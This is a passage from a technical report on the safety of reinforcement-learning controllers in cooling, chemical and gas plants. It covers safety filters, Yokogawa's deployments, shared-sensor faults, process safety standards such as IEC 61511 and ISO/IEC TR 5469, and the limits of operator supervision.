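The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. In another review, Su and colleagues found few real-world tests in power systems, and those were mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

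### What a proof covers

A proof about a filter covers a mathematical description of the plant, so it applies to the real plant only as far as that description is right about the equipment, the sensors and the disturbances. The water example shows what happens when the description of each is slightly wrong, using a filter that has plenty of cooling available but makes no allowance for error.

If the water warms by 0.7°F per step instead of the 0.5°F the model assumes, the temperature settles at about 45.67°F. The filter still limits the temperature because the barrier rule also applies outside the safe set and requires more cooling the further the water is above the limit. Ames and colleagues consider this pull back towards the safe set a practical benefit of the method. This would be enough for an office building, but not for a vessel that bursts when it crosses its limit.

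If the temperature sensor reads 0.3°F too low, a filter with a 45°F limit lets the water approach 45.3°F. Engineers can allow for this by setting the limit at 44.7°F, but only if they know how large the error can be.

A safety filter can fail when a disturbance is larger than it assumes. If the water is at 44.9°F and a sudden load warms it by 1.5°F in one step, the water reaches 45.93°F before the filter can respond, even with the 2.35 units of cooling it has already ordered. The hot-water tank has the same weakness. Its proof assumes that the inlet delivers at most 2 litres a second. If the inlet delivers 3, opening the valve at 93 litres can overfill the tank. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that case.

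Readings can also exceed a limit between two steps. A pressure can rise and fall again within five minutes, and a filter that predicts only the value at the end of the interval would miss the peak. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) shows how to add a margin for what may happen between decisions.

A wider allowance for each kind of error makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it requires more cooling capacity and reduces savings. The allowance should be based on the plant's own records and can be tested during operation. If the filter assumes that its temperature predictions are accurate to within 0.2°F, the local control system can compare each prediction with the next reading. An error of 0.3°F shows that an assumption behind the proof has failed, and the system can then switch to the fallback while the water is still well below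 its temperature limit.

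## Reinforcement learning in chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has supplied reinforcement learning controllers to a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller in Japan moves valves directly, with no feedback loop beneath it, and does work previously done by people rather than by automatic rules. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling the controller as a standard part of a plant's own control system, so it can now run inside the system that checks it.

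### How the algorithm learns from few trials

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa cites a 2018 conference paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*, as the algorithm's source. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP needs only around 30 learning trials.

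Dynamic policy programming limits how far each update can change the policy. Leaving out some details, the new probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q$ is the predicted total reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a controller chooses among five valve movements with a probability of 20% each, and a trial suggests that one of them earns one point more than the others. With $\eta = 1$, its probability rises to about 40% and the others fall to about 15%. A program that always switched to the apparent best action would now choose it every time, even if the trial had been misleading.

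The kernel is a formula for how similar two situations are. The program predicts the reward in a new situation mainly from similar ones that it has already seen, so each trial also informs it about neighbouring states. A common kernel for two tank levels $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With $\sigma$ set to 2 percentage points, levels one point apart have a similarity of 0.88, and levels ten points apart have a similarity of almost zero. In a state unlike anything in training, all the similarities are close to zero, so the controller has little basis for preferring one action over another. Yokogawa says its controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but this kind of kernel gives no reason to expect the controller to handle situations far from its training data.

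"Factorial" means the program splits the policy into parts that each cover some of the plant's controls. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost 10 million combinations, but only 50 separate movements to evaluate. However, a policy split this way may coordinate the valves less well when the right movement for one depends on what another is doing.

Later papers developed the method on the same simulated plant, which makes vinyl acetate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the work as a first step towards controlling real chemical plants. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) presents a version designed to keep improving even when engineers choose its learning settings badly.

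The general method is therefore public, but Yokogawa does not appear to have published the rewards, inputs or limits that it used at its customers' plants. Kanokogi also says that few trials were needed partly because of the company's own knowledge of process control, which outsiders cannot check.

### A test on three water tanks

The clearest published experiment is in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020). It tested KDPP, the earlier method that FKDPP extends, on a training rig at Yokogawa with three tanks stacked one above another. A valve controls the flow into the top tank, and the controller has to keep the bottom tank 30% full. This is hard to do by hand because the water takes time to reach it.

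Every two seconds, the controller could leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. Its reward was

$$R = 0.1 \times (30 - |L - 30|)$$

where $L$ is the level of the bottom tank in percent. The reward is 3 at the target and 0 when the tank is empty. Each trial started with an empty tank and lasted 200 decisions, so 30 trials gave 6,000 decisions. Learning took about four hours, including the time to drain the tank between trials.

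The team repeated the training ten times with one set of readings per decision, and ten times with four sets taken half a second apart.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level after settling period |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings | Did not settle reliably | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| Learned, four sets of readings | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The extra readings probably helped because they showed whether the levels were rising or falling. With them, the controller learned to start closing the valve before the water reached 30%, and it hardly overshot. The PID loop overshot but ended closer to the target. Takami and colleagues had tuned it with the Ziegler–Nichols method, a standard procedure that often causes overshoot, so more careful tuning might have reduced the difference in overshoot.

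The small valve movements also work as an action constraint. A valve that can move by at most 3 points every two seconds needs 34 seconds to close from half open, whatever the controller has learned. Engineers could use the same design in a real plant, although Yokogawa has not published which movements its controllers may choose there.

A production plant cannot empty its vessels 30 times to train a controller, and Yokogawa trains its plant controllers in simulators. Needing fewer trials still saves time in a simulator. The one that Chervonyi and colleagues built for cooling plants takes ten seconds per step. At that speed, 6,000 decisions would take about 17 hours, and the 100,000 that Zhao and colleagues used would take more than 11 days.

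### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, belonged to JSR until April 2022, when that part of the company's business became ENEOS Materials. The learned controller operates two valves on a distillation column for butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column separates liquids by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and the substances that boil most easily rise as vapour. Too little heat leaves impurities in the product, and too much wastes steam.

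Operators used to set the valves by hand. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID nor advanced process control, which uses a model to adjust the setpoints of PID loops, could do this. The companies do not appear to have published any attempts to automate the column with either method.

The controller ran the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Its commands went through the plant's distributed control system. Kanokogi says nobody had to intervene, though staff still monitored the column from the control room. The trade publication AEI reports that rain and snow caused sudden temperature changes during the trial and that the product met its quality standards.

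Even with no interventions, 840 hours is too short to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the controller needs one about every 12 days. The trial also covered only part of a winter. The companies then kept the controller running, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it after almost a year, as Yokogawa (2023) announced that March. Masataka Masutani, head of production technology at ENEOS Materials, said that neither the seasons nor regular maintenance had affected its stability. His statement, which Yokogawa published, is useful evidence from the plant's operator, but it gives no count of interventions or broken limits during that period. Yokogawa's undated customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the controller as still in use.

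Yokogawa reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", so it does not cover the whole plant and may not cover the whole column. If holding the level accounted for a quarter of the column's steam, the saving for the column would be 10%.

The comparison with manual control also doesn't show how much of the saving came from RL. Operators had good reason to use extra steam, since impure product costs money. Any automatic controller that responded more often than they did might have saved some of that steam. A fairer test would alternate weekly between the learned controller and a well-tuned conventional one, as Luo and colleagues did daily in their buildings.

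Yokogawa called this the first formal adoption of RL for the direct control of a plant. The claim rests on a March 2023 search by the research firm IoT Analytics, which used public sources and so could not have found undisclosed controllers. It also depends on whether Google's earlier cooling system counts as RL control of a plant.

### Falling back to a person

In most of the cooling plants, a set of automatic rules can take over when the learned controller stops. At Yokkaichi, a person controlled the valves before the AI did. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the production team can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these valves apparently means manual control.

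This kind of fallback is slower and depends on staffing. If the controller stops at night, the valves may have to stay where they are until an operator who can run the column by hand takes over. Masutani mentions the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's main difficulties. The controller is therefore most useful in plants that are losing experienced operators, where the manual fallback is also likely to get weaker.

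A simple automatic controller could cover the interval. It would only have to keep the column within safe limits for perhaps half an hour, even if it wasted steam or made an unsaleable product. The Simplex design described earlier allows for this difference in performance between the backup and main controllers. The plant also kept its interlocks and safety instrumentation, according to Le Fil IA.

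### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide. A gas plant removes these acid gases by washing the raw gas with a liquid containing amines, chemicals that bind to them. Steam then heats the liquid to drive the acid gases off, and pumps return it for reuse.

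Several FKDPP controllers run this process together. Yokogawa built a simulator to train them, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to CENTUM VP, its distributed control system, so that the existing safety functions would still apply. These are probably the "three steps" for safe operation that Kanokogi mentioned in 2022 without listing them. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases, each covering more of the process, until they controlled its core.

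Initial results showed that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa also reports a more stable process and a significant decrease in manual intervention, which implies that operators still intervened sometimes. It does not quantify this decrease or state the baseline for the savings, and it notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way. The figures cannot show whether RL works better at Yokkaichi or at Fadhili, because the processes and probably the baselines are different.

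The savings should also be judged together with the purity of the gas. Using less amine or steam tends to leave more hydrogen sulphide in the product, so a controller rewarded for saving them will tend to operate close to the purity limit. A cooling controller tends towards warmer water for the same reason. Yokogawa published no purity measurements with the savings.

When a plant has several controllers, their combined changes can be unsafe even if each change is safe alone. For example, if one controller reduces the amine flow by 5% while another reduces the steam, the two changes together could push the gas over the limit. A check that tests each command separately would miss this, so the plant also needs limits on the combined result. Yokogawa describes the controllers as coordinated but does not explain how.

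### From a separate computer to the control station

Yokogawa first sold FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers installed next to the equipment. It launched the service in February 2023 and promoted it as usable by people who are not AI experts (Yokogawa, 2023). In a test on an experimental furnace, the learned controller settled in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for an automatically tuned PID loop. The software can act every hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a person to review each action.

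Yokogawa put CENTUM R7.02 on sale on 19 November 2026, with AI functions included as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). The most detailed account in a Western language comes from Le Fil IA, an automated news service that publishes without human review, so some details may be wrong. It describes an "AI control block" inside the field control station, the on-site computer that runs the plant's ordinary feedback loops. The block calculates commands using a model that FKDPP produced in a simulator. The plant's operator evaluates the model before putting it into service, and staff then monitor the block on their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop.

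This removes the remote link that Google's cloud controller depends on. An outside network can no longer delay commands, and attackers have one fewer way to reach the controller, although engineers still need a secure way to load new models. Familiar screens should make it easier to see what the controller is doing and to switch it off. They could also make the controller look more predictable than it is, since an engineer can work out a PID loop's response from its three terms but cannot easily work out how a learned policy will respond.

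The arrangement may also reduce the separation between the learned controller and the system that checks it. The table compares several faults, assuming the block shares a processor with the ordinary loops and engineers have not added a separate check.

| Fault | Cloud controller with a local check | Block inside the control station |
|---|---|---|
| The outside network fails | Commands stop and the plant has to fall back | The block keeps working |
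| The learned controller's software crashes or runs too slowly | The ordinary loops keep running on other hardware | The ordinary loops may be affected too |
| The learned controller chooses a harmful action | The local check can refuse it | Only limits and interlocks in the same station can stop it |
| An engineer enters a wrong limit | The other list of limits may still be correct | There may be no other list |
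| A shared sensor gives a wrong reading | Both the controller and the check may be misled | The same |

The second row matters most for the fallback, because separate hardware makes it easier to protect the conventional controller from faults in the learned one. Software can also protect it within one station by giving each block its own memory and a fixed share of computing time, but the manufacturer then has to demonstrate that this separation works.

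If the model stays fixed after training, the operator's tests still apply to it months later, which is not true of a controller that retrains every day.

### Which limits surround the block

According to Yokogawa's notes to its 2022 announcement, CENTUM VP, the system used in the earlier trial, has interlocks and can connect to safety instrumented systems, emergency shutdown systems and fire and gas protection. Those functions do not establish which limits apply to the new AI block in R7.02. It remains unclear whether the station limits the block's output and rate of change by default, or whether engineers have to set up those limits at each site.

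The default matters because, as in the NI equipment described earlier, a limit that protects one type of command may not apply to another. An interlock that stops a pump from starting with a closed valve may also have no rule against a valve that is 10% too far open for an hour. Before switching the block on, a plant could send it false readings and confirm that the station keeps the output within range, limits how fast it changes and hands over control as planned.

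R7.02 also includes AI Estimation, which, according to Le Fil IA, calculates quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. It runs on a separate station and displays how much each input contributed to the estimate. A plant that used this estimate to check the learned controller would be relying on one learned model to catch another's errors. If the same faulty temperature sensor fed both, the estimate could look normal while the product went out of range, so a safety limit also needs a direct measurement.

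## Faults that pass every check, and independent protection systems

If all of a plant's checks rely on the same sensor, model or limit, an error in it can get past every check. Hazardous plants therefore have a separate shutdown system with its own sensors and valves. International standards limit how much engineers may rely on the ordinary control system for protection, and current guidance advises caution about using learned components in the shutdown system.

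### Two sensors that disagree

The learned controller that Luo and colleagues tested set a chiller to 47°F so that the sensor on the main supply pipe would read 45°F, the limit. They list this among the controller's improvements, which is fair if the chiller's own sensor was reading 2°F too high. But the readings would be the same if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low.

| Faulty sensor | Chiller setpoint (°F) | Main sensor reading (°F) | Actual water temperature (°F) |
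|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor, 2°F too high | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Chiller sensor, 2°F too high | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| Main sensor, 2°F too low | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| Main sensor, 2°F too low | 47 | 45 | 47 |

In the last row, the water is 2°F over the limit and every check passes. The setpoint is within its permitted range of 40 to 52°F. The networks correctly predict a reading of 45°F, so the learned controller's filter accepts the action. The monitoring detects no violation, so the fallback does not start. A conventional controller with a fixed setpoint of 45°F would have stayed within the limit whichever sensor was wrong, though it might have wasted some energy.

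The team could detect this kind of disagreement by comparing the two sensors when only one chiller was running. All the water in the main pipe then comes from that chiller, so the readings should nearly match. A mismatch shows that a sensor is wrong, and a technician with a calibrated thermometer could find out which one. The fault is harder to find when several chillers are running. If three chillers supply equal flows and one chiller's sensor is off by 2°F, the temperature in the main pipe changes by only about 0.7°F.

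A shared model can cause the same problem. Suppose a simulator underestimates how fast the pressure rises in a distillation column. A controller trained in that simulator will learn to react too late, tests in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake, and a safety filter based on the same equations will not block the controller's actions.

Engineers can reduce this risk by using different kinds of checks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report republished unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), suggests using different teams, training data, hardware and sensor types. Different teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same wrong limit.

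### Why small errors matter more near a limit

A controller that saves energy by running close to a limit has little room for measurement error. Suppose the main sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°F. When the sensor reads 42°F, there is about a 0.1% chance that the water is really above the 45°F limit. When it reads 44.5°F, the chance is about 31%.

If the sensor reads too high, the controller keeps the water colder than necessary and wastes energy. A sensor that reads too low is more dangerous because the controller lets the water get too warm, but this uses less energy and so makes the controller's results look better. In the office plant that Zhao and colleagues simulated, water 2°F warmer would make the chiller about 3% more efficient, so a plant could report a saving that came partly from breaking its own limit.

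Errors in the energy measurements can mislead the controller too. If the power meter on one of three identical pumps reads 10% low, the controller will tend to choose that pump even though it uses as much energy as the others. TR 5469 describes a broader version of this problem, in which a program earns a high reward without achieving the intended result, and suggests using an independent system to verify the reward. In a cooling plant, the electricity supplier's meter could provide this check for total energy use.

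### Drift, missing limits and manipulated data

Sensors can also go wrong gradually. If a main sensor drifts down by 0.1°F a month, its readings will be 2°F too low after 20 months. If the networks retrain on recent readings every day, their predictions will follow the drift and keep matching the sensor. Comparing each prediction with the next reading, as suggested earlier for safety filters, would therefore miss the fault, but regularly calibrating the sensor against a separate instrument would reveal it.

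A limit can also become wrong while every sensor stays accurate. TR 5469 gives the example of a program that judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the old distance may no longer be safe. Similarly, if new servers in a data centre produce more heat, the room will warm up faster after a cooling failure, and a temperature limit that used to give staff ten minutes to respond may give them only five.

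No check can detect a violation of a limit that nobody has listed. Chemical plants commonly look for missing limits with a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. It makes sense to repeat the study when a plant installs a learned controller, because the controller may use combinations of settings that the operators never tried.

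An attacker could produce the same effect as drift by lowering the main sensor's reading by 2°F, without breaking into the learned controller or the local check. CISA warns that attackers may manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get past safety measures. It recommends training staff to compare the system's output with other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and what they can see or hear.

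### A separate system that shuts the plant down

A safety instrumented system brings a process to a safe state when a dangerous condition occurs, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. On a distillation column, it might work as follows:

1. A dedicated pressure sensor measures the pressure at the top of the column.
2. A separate computer, called the logic solver, compares the reading with a fixed trip point.
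3. If the pressure is too high, the logic solver cuts the power to a dedicated steam valve.
4. A spring closes the valve, and the column stops receiving heat.

The valve in this design also closes if the power fails. Other processes need an active response, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops a reaction. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says active protection depends heavily on supplies such as electricity and compressed air, so it treats those supplies as part of the protection system.

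Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern much of this work. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries, such as chemical works and refineries. Both grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
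|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These figures apply to functions that the plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, the levels specify a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

Designers keep protection separate from control mainly because a shared part that fails can both cause a dangerous condition and prevent the response to it. If the pressure sensor on the column sticks at a normal value, the controller may keep adding heat, and a shutdown system using the same sensor will not react. HSE also asks designers to consider shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance. For example, a technician who calibrates two separate sensors against the same faulty instrument gives both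 the same error.

A safety instrumented system responds only to the hazards it was designed for. Water at 47°F in an office cooling plant would probably not trip it, because the water makes people uncomfortable but does not endanger them. This separate shutdown system therefore does not make up for poor checks on comfort, product quality or wear.

### How much credit the ordinary control system can get

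Under IEC 61511, engineers can credit a protective function inside the ordinary control system with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten, so they must assume it fails at least one time in ten. Ed Marszal, head of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee on these standards, explained the rule in a 2025 podcast.

His main example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, which may be fatal if they contain toxic or flammable material at high pressure. The safety instrumented system shuts off the fuel, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive. Many companies therefore delay the shutdown and program the ordinary control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. If the flow returns in time, the furnace can keep running.

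Turning down the flame makes the plant safer, so the company can take credit for it, up to the factor of ten. But the company has to document and test the function, protect it from tampering, and show that it is independent of whatever caused the low flow. If a faulty flow sensor was the cause, the company can't take credit for a function that reads the same sensor.

The standard also allows at most two functions in one accident scenario to depend on the ordinary control system. Marszal describes a case that exceeds this limit, in which that system would control the flow, sound the high-temperature alarm and turn down the flame.

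The same rules would apply if a company wanted to count the local check on a learned controller as protection against a dangerous event. The company could claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the check. A mathematical proof would not raise that limit for a safety filter running inside an ordinary control system. If the learned controller and the check shared a processor or sensor, as they might with Yokogawa's new control block, the company would first have to show that a single fault could not disable both.

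Engineers may not assume that the ordinary control system is very reliable, either. HSE does not let a company claim that a control system fails less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the company treats that system as safety-related. A company therefore could not justify a weaker shutdown system by claiming that its learned controller fails only once a century, unless it treated the controller as safety-related.

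### Multiplying the layers

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the protection. Engineers start with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a control failure, and multiply it by the probability that each independent layer fails. With invented figures for an upset that could rupture a vessel, the calculation is

$$0.1 \text{ upsets a year} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ accidents a year}$$

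The 0.1 is the probability that an alarm, including the operator's response, fails to stop the upset, and the 0.01 is the probability that the shutdown system fails. The result is an average of one accident every 10,000 years. The table shows how this rate changes with the number of upsets and with shared sensors.

| Situation | Upsets a year | Alarm failure | Shutdown failure | Accidents a year | Average interval |
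|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Five times as many upsets | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Alarm shares the faulty sensor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Alarm and shutdown share the faulty sensor | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

A learned controller could cause more upsets by running closer to the limits, even if the alarm and shutdown system stay the same. If upsets became five times as frequent, the shutdown system could fail no more than 0.2% of the time, instead of 1%, to keep the accident rate at 0.0001 a year. A learned controller could also reduce upsets by keeping the process steadier, as Yokogawa reports at Fadhili, and the accident rate would then fall in proportion.

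The rows with a shared sensor assume that this sensor causes every upset. If it causes only one in five, the alarm still works normally for the others, and the total is

$$(0.02 \times 1 \times 0.01) + (0.08 \times 0.1 \times 0.01) = 0.00028$$

That is still nearly three times the original estimate. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would report 0.0001, because nothing in the calculation shows whether the layers are independent.

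### What an accident-free record can show

Luo and colleagues mention no injuries or damaged equipment. Two short trials in commercial buildings would be unlikely to cause any, so they provide little evidence about rare accidents in hazardous plants.

Engineers would need about 30,000 accident-free plant-years to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the accident rate is below 0.0001 a year. They therefore have to rely on calculations like the one above and on records of less serious events.

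Counting upsets would provide evidence much sooner. Twenty similar plants running for five years would have about ten upsets at the original rate and about fifty at the higher one, a difference that would be easy to detect.

CISA asks owners to report AI-related security incidents voluntarily. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to tell customers if they discover that a system can take inappropriate actions. A supplier with controllers at several sites could then warn every site about a fault found at one of them.

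### What the standards and guidance say about AI

According to TR 5469, as republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI in 2024, and some prohibited it. The report gives an example scheme that classifies AI by its use. Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and Level B covers AI used to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs the safety system. A learned controller that causes more or fewer upsets fits this description. Level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

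A second scale classifies the technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can meet them with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. A Class III controller would therefore have no recognised route to approval at Level C, and its owner would need to separate it well enough to reach Level D.

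Levels A to C also apply only to AI that stops learning once development ends, which excludes a model that retrains every day. Daily retraining would be hard to justify in a hazardous plant where the controller can cause dangerous upsets. It is not necessarily unsafe in an office building, which may have no safety function of this kind.

TR 5469 describes problems and possible methods, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists three uses that this part will cover: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for designing or checking safety functions. Most plants with a learned controller would come under the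 second. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Neither part appears to be final yet.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning. It states that people remain responsible for functional safety and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own. Its firmest advice is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises owners to expand their existing safety procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

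### Learned components inside the protection system

The best argument for using machine learning in a protection system is that it could recognise danger earlier. A conventional shutdown function usually compares one or a few readings with fixed trip points. A learned detector could combine dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows, and might recognise a runaway reaction while each reading was still normal. A learned detector could also monitor the protection system's sensors for signs of failure, without deciding when to shut the plant down.

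The main difficulty is showing that such a detector is reliable enough. For a simple sensor, engineers can estimate the average probability of failure from its rate of dangerous hidden failures, $\lambda$, and the time between tests, $T$:

$$\text{probability of failure} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With 0.02 such failures a year and one test a year, the result is 0.01. Testing twice a year halves it. A neural network does not wear out in this way. If it gives the wrong answer for a rare combination of readings, it may pass every test that leaves out that combination. TR 5469 warns that networks can also give wrong answers high confidence scores, so the scores may not reveal the problem.

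Testing the detector on real emergencies would take too long. It would have to respond correctly to about 300 in a row to show, at the 95% confidence level, that it fails less than 1% of the time. At a plant with one emergency every ten years, that would take about 3,000 years. Simulated emergencies would be quicker, but there is little data from real ones to check a simulator against.

The effect of adding a learned detector depends on whether it can only start a shutdown or can also prevent one. Suppose it can only start one, and the conventional shutdown function fails in 1% of emergencies. If the detector catches half of the emergencies that the conventional function misses, the combined failure rate drops to 0.5%. If it catches none of them, the conventional function still works as before.

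This arrangement also causes false alarms. A detector that checks the plant every five minutes and raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks would cause about ten unnecessary shutdowns a year. Restarting a plant costs money and can be dangerous. Marszal's furnace, for example, has to be cleared of gas and relit.

Requiring both the learned detector and the conventional function to call for a shutdown could avoid these unnecessary ones, but the system would miss more emergencies. If the detector misses 10% of emergencies and its errors are independent of the conventional function's, the combined failure rate rises from 1% to 10.9%, and the accident rate in the example above becomes about 11 times as high. A learned detector is therefore much easier to justify as an additional way to start a shutdown than as a way to block one. Until its reliability can be shown, the plant's safety calculation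 should include no risk reduction from it.

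## What operators do, and how well people supervise automatic controllers

People can overrule the learned controller in all the working plants described so far. This override protects a plant only if someone notices a problem in time and can deal with it. Experiments suggest that people often supervise reliable automation poorly, but researchers disagree about how far this applies to experienced operators. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well operators supervise a learned controller in a working plant.

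### Four ways to divide the work

Researchers have graded automation on fine scales since the 1970s, but four arrangements cover most industrial cases.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Decides, then carries it out | Google's 2016 system; the first six months at ENEOS Materials |
| Approval | Prepares an action and waits | Accepts or rejects it | A program that asks an operator before starting a chiller |
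| Supervisory control | Acts by itself | Watches and can stop it | Google's 2018 system; BCOOLER; the column at Yokkaichi |
| Acting alone | Acts by itself | Cannot step in before it acts | A safety instrumented system closing a steam valve |

The table's only example of a machine acting alone is a conventional shutdown system, and none of the documented learned controllers has that much independence. However, operators may not follow the formal arrangement. If an operator accepts every proposal without reading it, requiring approval gives no more protection than supervisory control. Similarly, a supervised controller is effectively acting alone if nobody is watching it at night.

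### What operators keep under supervisory control

When the machine makes the routine adjustments, people still have six tasks:

- Setting limits, such as how warm the supply water may get and which machines the controller may use.
- Enabling the controller, and keeping it off when conditions don't suit it, for instance during repairs to a chiller.
- Watching the plant and the controller for signs of trouble.
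- Overriding a single command, or leaving AI control altogether.
- Handling faults that software cannot fix, such as a stuck valve or a broken sensor.
- Answering for the result to customers, regulators and anyone who is harmed.

An engineer can spend a day deciding on a limit and ask a colleague to check it, but an operator may have to override a controller within minutes, while alarms are sounding. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes planned operator actions from operator interventions, which are responses to an alarm or a deviation. It warns that a wrong or late response can itself cause an incident. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, therefore requires designers to include the operator's role when they analyse and test a safety system.

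The last task, answering for the controller's decisions, depends on the others. It is fair to hold a manager responsible for those decisions only if the staff had the information, time and authority to change them.

### Why people cannot approve every action

An operator who spent two minutes reviewing each of a controller's 288 daily decisions would need 9.6 hours a day. Google's operators had already found that carrying out a program's advice by hand was too much work.

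More staff would not solve the problem, because a reviewer has little basis for judging a proposal. BCOOLER picks one action from about 100,000 candidates by comparing small differences in predicted power. An operator can see that a setpoint of 46°F is reasonable, but not whether 45°F would have been better. Harmful proposals may also be rare. If one in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every three and a half days, among hundreds of harmless ones that look similar.

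Waiting for approval also has a drawback. If the operator takes four minutes to approve an action, the plant carries it out just before the next set of readings arrives.

A more practical option is to require approval only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. In Luo and colleagues' plant, the two-hour rule limited chiller switching to about a dozen changes a day, so reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 24 minutes a day. Small setpoint changes could go ahead without approval, since the next decision can usually correct them.

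### What an override needs

An override works only if the operator notices the problem in time, knows what to do, and can still run the plant afterwards. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three hold about 73% of the time.

Operators can have little time to intervene. In the earlier chiller example, the water warmed by 0.5°F every five minutes, and the conventional controller had to take over by 43.5°F to keep it below 45°F. An alarm at 42.5°F gives the operator ten minutes. An operator who takes two minutes to reach the screen, five to find the cause and one to switch controllers has two minutes to spare. If another alarm delays the operator by three minutes, the switch comes too late, even though the operator did everything correctly.

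Running the plant afterwards is much easier where conventional rules can take over than at Yokkaichi, where the operator apparently has to set the column's valves by hand. The operator also has to choose the right response, because switching controllers will not help if both use the same faulty sensor.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument about this problem is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then mainly watches for rare failures and takes over when one occurs. These are the hardest parts of the old job, and the operator gets less practice for them than before.

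Bainbridge describes several things that an operator loses:

- **Manual skill.** An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator gradually becomes an inexperienced one.
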